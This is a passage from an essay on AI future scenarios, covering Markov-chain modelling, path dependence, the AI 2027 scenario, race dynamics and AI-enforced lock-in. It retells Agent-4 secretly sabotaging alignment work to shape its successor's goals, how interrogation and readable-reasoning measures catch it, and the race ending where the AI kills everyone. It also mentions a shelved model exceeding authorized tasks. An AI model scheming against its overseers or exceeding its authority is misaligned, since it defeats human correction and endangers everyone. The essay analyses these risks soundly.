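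The two sites differ most on AI-Dystopia and Singularia, and the different dates in their questions may explain part of the gap. Somebody who expected a dystopia in 2050 to give way to Singularia by 2150 would be right to answer the two questions differently. Neither question covers what happens before its date. A world that looks like Futurama in 2050 might have spent the 2030s in AI-Dystopia.

### A model with invented numbers

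A simple model can show how such routes affect the final outcome. The probabilities below are invented for illustration. Each row starts from one scenario and gives the chance that the world will be in each of the four scenarios a decade later.

| From | To Futurama | To AI-Dystopia | To Singularia | To Paperclipalypse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futurama | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| AI-Dystopia | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
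| Singularia | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclipalypse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Mathematicians call this a Markov chain. Singularia and Paperclipalypse are absorbing states, meaning that a world that enters one never leaves.

Let F be the chance of eventually reaching Singularia from Futurama, and D the chance from AI-Dystopia. After one decade, a world in Futurama has either reached Singularia, become extinct, or arrived somewhere from which its chance is again F or D. The same reasoning applies to AI-Dystopia, so

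F = 0.80F + 0.10D + 0.08

D = 0.05F + 0.85D + 0.04.

The first equation simplifies to F = 0.5D + 0.4 and the second to D = F/3 + 4/15, which gives F = 0.64 and D = 0.48. A world that starts in Futurama therefore has a 64% chance of ending in Singularia and a 36% chance of extinction. From AI-Dystopia, the chances are 48% and 52%. Either starting point has only a 10% chance per decade of reaching a permanent state, so after a century 35% of worlds would still be in Futurama or AI-Dystopia.

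Changing one probability at a time shows which moves between scenarios matter most. In each case below, the chance of staying in the same scenario changes so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

| Change | Singularia from Futurama | Singularia from AI-Dystopia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 48% |
| Halve the slide from Futurama to AI-Dystopia | 70% | 50% |
| Halve the direct risk of extinction from Futurama | 68% | 49% |
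| Double the rate of recovery from AI-Dystopia | 67% | 53% |

With these numbers, preventing a slide into dystopia reduces the risk of extinction slightly more than halving the direct risk from Futurama does. Other numbers could easily reverse that order. But the example is relevant to an old disagreement that a commenter called matt saw in the five scenarios. One camp in AI safety worries that Futurama will turn into AI-Dystopia, while the other worries about getting Paperclipalypse instead of Singularia. In matt's view, each camp regarded its own pair of outcomes as the only possible ones. If the world can move between the pairs, laws against mass surveillance or concentrated power may also reduce the risk of extinction.

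The result is very different without permanent states. Suppose Futurama and AI-Dystopia are the only scenarios, and the world still moves between them with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05 per decade. In the long run, movement in the two directions must balance:

0.10 × (chance of Futurama) = 0.05 × (chance of AI-Dystopia).

In the long run, the world has a one-third chance of being in Futurama and a two-thirds chance of being in AI-Dystopia, wherever it started. After a century, the chance of being in Futurama is 46% for a world that began there and 27% for one that began in AI-Dystopia. After three centuries, the chances are 34% and 33%. Getting the world into Futurama once would therefore have only a temporary effect, but permanently halving the rate of decline would raise the long-run chance of Futurama from a third to a half.

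The model omits AI-Fizzle and treats the whole world as being in one scenario, although Denmark could resemble Futurama while another country had an automated police state. It also keeps every probability constant, whereas rapid AI progress might concentrate most of the risk in a few years. Finally, it doesn't show which human choices lie behind each probability. The 0.10 might represent the chance of a failed vote on surveillance or of a successful coup, and anyone trying to change it would need to know which.

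Finally, the model has no memory. Two worlds now in Futurama have identical prospects, even if one arrived there yesterday after decades of dictatorship.

### When early events matter most

In a path-dependent process, earlier events affect later ones. The standard example is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same color, and repeats this forever.

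Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, and you return each ball you draw along with another of the same color. If the first ball drawn is red, the share of red balls rises from 50% to 67%, which makes the next draw more likely to be red too. By the hundredth draw, the urn holds 101 balls, so one more changes the share by less than a percentage point. The share eventually settles somewhere between 0% and 100%, with every value equally likely. Two people following the same rules might end up with urns that are 90% red and 20% red. The final share isn't fixed at the start, but it becomes very hard to change as the urn fills.

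The economist Brian Arthur showed in a 1989 article how markets can behave similarly. Suppose two technologies, A and B, both become more useful as more people adopt them. Half of all buyers naturally prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. If A gets ten buyers ahead, its popularity outweighs the preference for B, and everyone buys A from then on. A lead of ten for either technology is an absorbing state, and chance alone will produce one after an average of 100 buyers.

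The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first user and its value rises by 1 with each new user, while B starts at 4 and rises by 3. The first buyer chooses A because 10 is more than 4. Every later buyer does the same, because B still has no users. If everyone had chosen B instead, buyers from the fifth onward would have been better off.

The most famous supposed example is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that its layout, developed for the typewriters of the 1870s, survived because typists learned the layout that offices already had, and offices kept buying it because typists knew it. August Dvorak patented an alternative in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which the extra speed of Dvorak's layout covered the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

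Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990. They found that the Navy's experiments were poorly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. In a 1956 government test, typists needed more than 25 days of practice on Dvorak's keyboard to regain their old speed. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if retraining paid for itself in ten days, any large employer could have profited by retraining its typists.

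"The Fable of the Keys" is right that QWERTY is poor evidence that markets get stuck with expensive mistakes. QWERTY is still good evidence that an early choice can last, since few people would design that layout today. But the paper's economic argument depends on somebody being free to switch and keep the profit, as an office manager was in 1950. In an AI-Dystopia, the people who would gain most from leaving might have no power to do so, and the rulers would lose by letting them leave.

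### One vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes events month by month and then divides into two endings. One early decision determines which ending occurs. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it with four co-authors.

By September 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is running 300,000 copies of an AI researcher called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Agent-4 wants to keep gaining knowledge and influence, and secretly plans to make its successor serve its goals. The safety team notices that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 may have been sabotaging the work. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

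After someone leaks the safety team's memo to the press, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide what to do. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. The US government comes to trust the AI, which directs the building of a robot economy and then kills everyone with a biological weapon.

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain stops the copies from sharing a memory, so they have to send each other messages in English. Several dozen outside researchers question older copies separately, and the copies contradict each other, which provides enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement has to reason in readable English, so people can follow its plans. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, but safer successors eventually bring enormous prosperity.

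One changed vote would have produced a tie. Paleka thought a list of scenarios would miss small decisions like this. But the vote is decisive because the scenario was written that way, and having two endings doesn't imply that they are equally likely. The good ending needs much more luck after the vote. The researchers must find a method that works, China must accept a treaty, and the committee must allow a fair election. Kokotajlo and Lifland found this ending harder to write because it had to begin in such a difficult situation, and they called its technical assumptions optimistic.

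The slowdown can also branch, depending on what the ten to twenty executives and officials who control superintelligent AI do. They might let Congress take control, which would bring the world close to Singularia. Or they might use the AI to end democracy, and the AI Futures Project thinks they could then probably keep power indefinitely.

Most real decisions would involve more than one company. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the group published in January 2026, OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind. If OpenBrain alone stops, it loses its lead within weeks, so a single committee can't choose the ending.

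Whether companies race or stop may depend on what they expect of each other. Suppose each of two companies gains 4 if both stop, 1 if both race, 3 if it races alone and 0 if it stops alone. A company does better by stopping if it expects its rival to stop, since 4 is more than 3, and by racing if it expects its rival to race, since 1 is more than 0. With these numbers, it should stop if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to stop. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, both companies stopping and both racing are stable outcomes, and better information could move the companies from one to the other without any new technology.

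A paper quoted in Clark (2026, *Import AI 468*) found the same possibility in a more elaborate model of an AI race. In this model, companies with little trust in each other always race to disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping together and racing to disaster are both stable outcomes. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Clark concludes that any pause would require companies to share information that others could verify.

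The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed several times since it was published. At publication, its forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match the best human experts, but their median dates (the dates by which each thought it as likely as not) ranged from 2028 to 2035. One of them, Kokotajlo, moved his median from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). By April 2026, progress had led him to shorten his forecasts again, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

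In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the story. The predictions about the automation of programming had been good, but the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as expected. These were changes in what the forecasters believed, since nobody had deliberately altered the course of AI.

The August update also made future changes easier to interpret, because the forecasts from then on assumed that AI would advance as fast as technically possible. A delay by governments would therefore not prove them wrong. The same group recommends such a delay in *AI 2040* (2026), where the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Any scenario with only a few branches will omit some important possibilities, and one reader objected that this one leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies,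 which US law might already allow.

### Whether AI could make an arrangement permanent

The committee's indefinite rule would make AI-Dystopia an absorbing state too. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out the technical argument for this possibility in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. The philosopher William MacAskill builds on their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

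Suppose one government dominates the world and wants to enforce a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and makes enforcing it the AGI's goal. It gives the AGI authority over every military and police robot, then stores copies of the AGI in many places. As the working AGI learns and changes, the government regularly starts up the original version to check that the working one still has the same goal. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

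Keeping several copies of a file makes accidental damage very unlikely to last. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of developing an error at a particular place in the file between two checks. If each check compares three copies and keeps the value that most of them hold, that value is wrong 0.03% of the time, provided the errors are independent. With five copies, it is wrong 0.001% of the time.

The weak point is the AGI's judgement. An original AGI that never learns may misunderstand a world very different from the one it was trained in, while one that does learn may drift from its goal. Developers would also have to give the AI exactly the goal they intended. The model OpenAI shelved in September 2026 had trouble even staying within authorized tasks, so nobody could yet trust an AI to enforce a constitution for a thousand years. If governments tried too soon, they might bring about Paperclipalypse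 instead of a permanent constitution.

MacAskill expects the usual causes of political change to disappear as well.

| What has ended past regimes | How advanced AI might prevent it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Life extension, or digital copies of the ruler |
| New generations reject old values | Designers choose the preferences of new AIs and perhaps of children |
| Rebellion | Loyal AIs replace soldiers and officials |
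| New inventions upset the balance of power | Little remains to invent |
| Foreign rivals | One power rules, or defense becomes much easier than attack |

A regime wouldn't need all this at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can keep power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If that risk is 10% in the first period, 5% in the next, and halves in each later period, the regime has about an 81% chance of ruling forever. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the regime will eventually fall, though it has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or more than 10,000 years.

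The obvious objection is that every empire has changed or collapsed, including many whose rulers were confident that theirs would last. MacAskill answers that a roulette wheel also looks unpredictable until the ball settles into a slot. The comparison shows only that constant change can end, since we know how a roulette wheel works and have never seen a civilization settle. His better argument is the table's list of causes of change, because each one has depended on human mortality, disobedience or ignorance. But a regime that removed four of these causes could still fall to the fifth, or to one that nobody has listed.

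The simplest version also needs a single dominant power. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) gave that a 33% chance in November 2025. MacAskill thinks several powers could achieve much the same by agreeing to a treaty that AGIs enforce. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs design a new AI to uphold such a treaty, and chips that can run only that AI. But each government would have to inspect the other's AIs well enough to be sure of their goals.

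Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, acknowledges in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that little work supports his argument about lock-in, and he calls his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He still thinks a mostly digital society could stay stable for billions of years. The economist Robin Hanson replied to MacAskill in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power ruling all of Earth's civilization would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That is a reasonable objection to the word "forever", but people could still live under such a regime until then.

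Small risks matter over such periods. If Singularia had a 0.1% chance per decade of collapsing into extinction, half the worlds that reached it would be extinct after about 7,000 years. Eventually all of them would be extinct, since extinction would be the only absorbing state left, meaning the only one a world could not leave. The model's 64% is therefore either the chance of ending in a perfectly stable Singularia or the chance of ever reaching Singularia, whether or not it lasts.

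Even human extinction might not permanently end civilization. MacAskill thinks that if other mammals survived, it is more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at around 50%. A hostile AI might also build its own civilization. He argues that people who want to prevent an AI takeover are therefore already judging which civilization would be better, so they can't consistently dismiss all other attempts to influence the long-term future as hopeless.

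He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be, mostly through routes other than extinction or an AI takeover. This figure is a personal judgement. The more solid conclusion is that an arrangement can last permanently if everyone able to change it wants to keep it, even when change is physically possible.

### Acting before the effects are known

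Lock-in worsens what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

MacAskill's concept of escape velocity implies an earlier deadline for preventing a permanent dictatorship. A government that uses AI to secure ten years in power may already have passed the point of no return, even though nobody yet has the technology to rule forever. At that stage, it would look like an ordinary government with unusually good surveillance.

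The dilemma doesn't always hold, however. Countries removed lead from gasoline decades after industries had come to depend on it, and the EU banned nudification apps after people had started using them. Late control is usually possible if the people harmed can still organize, vote or sue. Pacing AI development would give them more time to see its effects while they can still respond.

Acting early is also risky, because a rule written in ignorance can become permanent too. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. By that standard, a treaty enforced by AGIs would need an expiry date and a way for both countries to amend it. MacAskill also thinks some such treaties would be worthwhile even if they didn't last forever.

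Making mistakes easy to correct does not help if a mistake leads to extinction or a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Waiting for clear evidence of these dangers may mean waiting too long, so people would have to decide much as the committee in *AI 2027* does, with a few suspicious test results and a rival two months behind.
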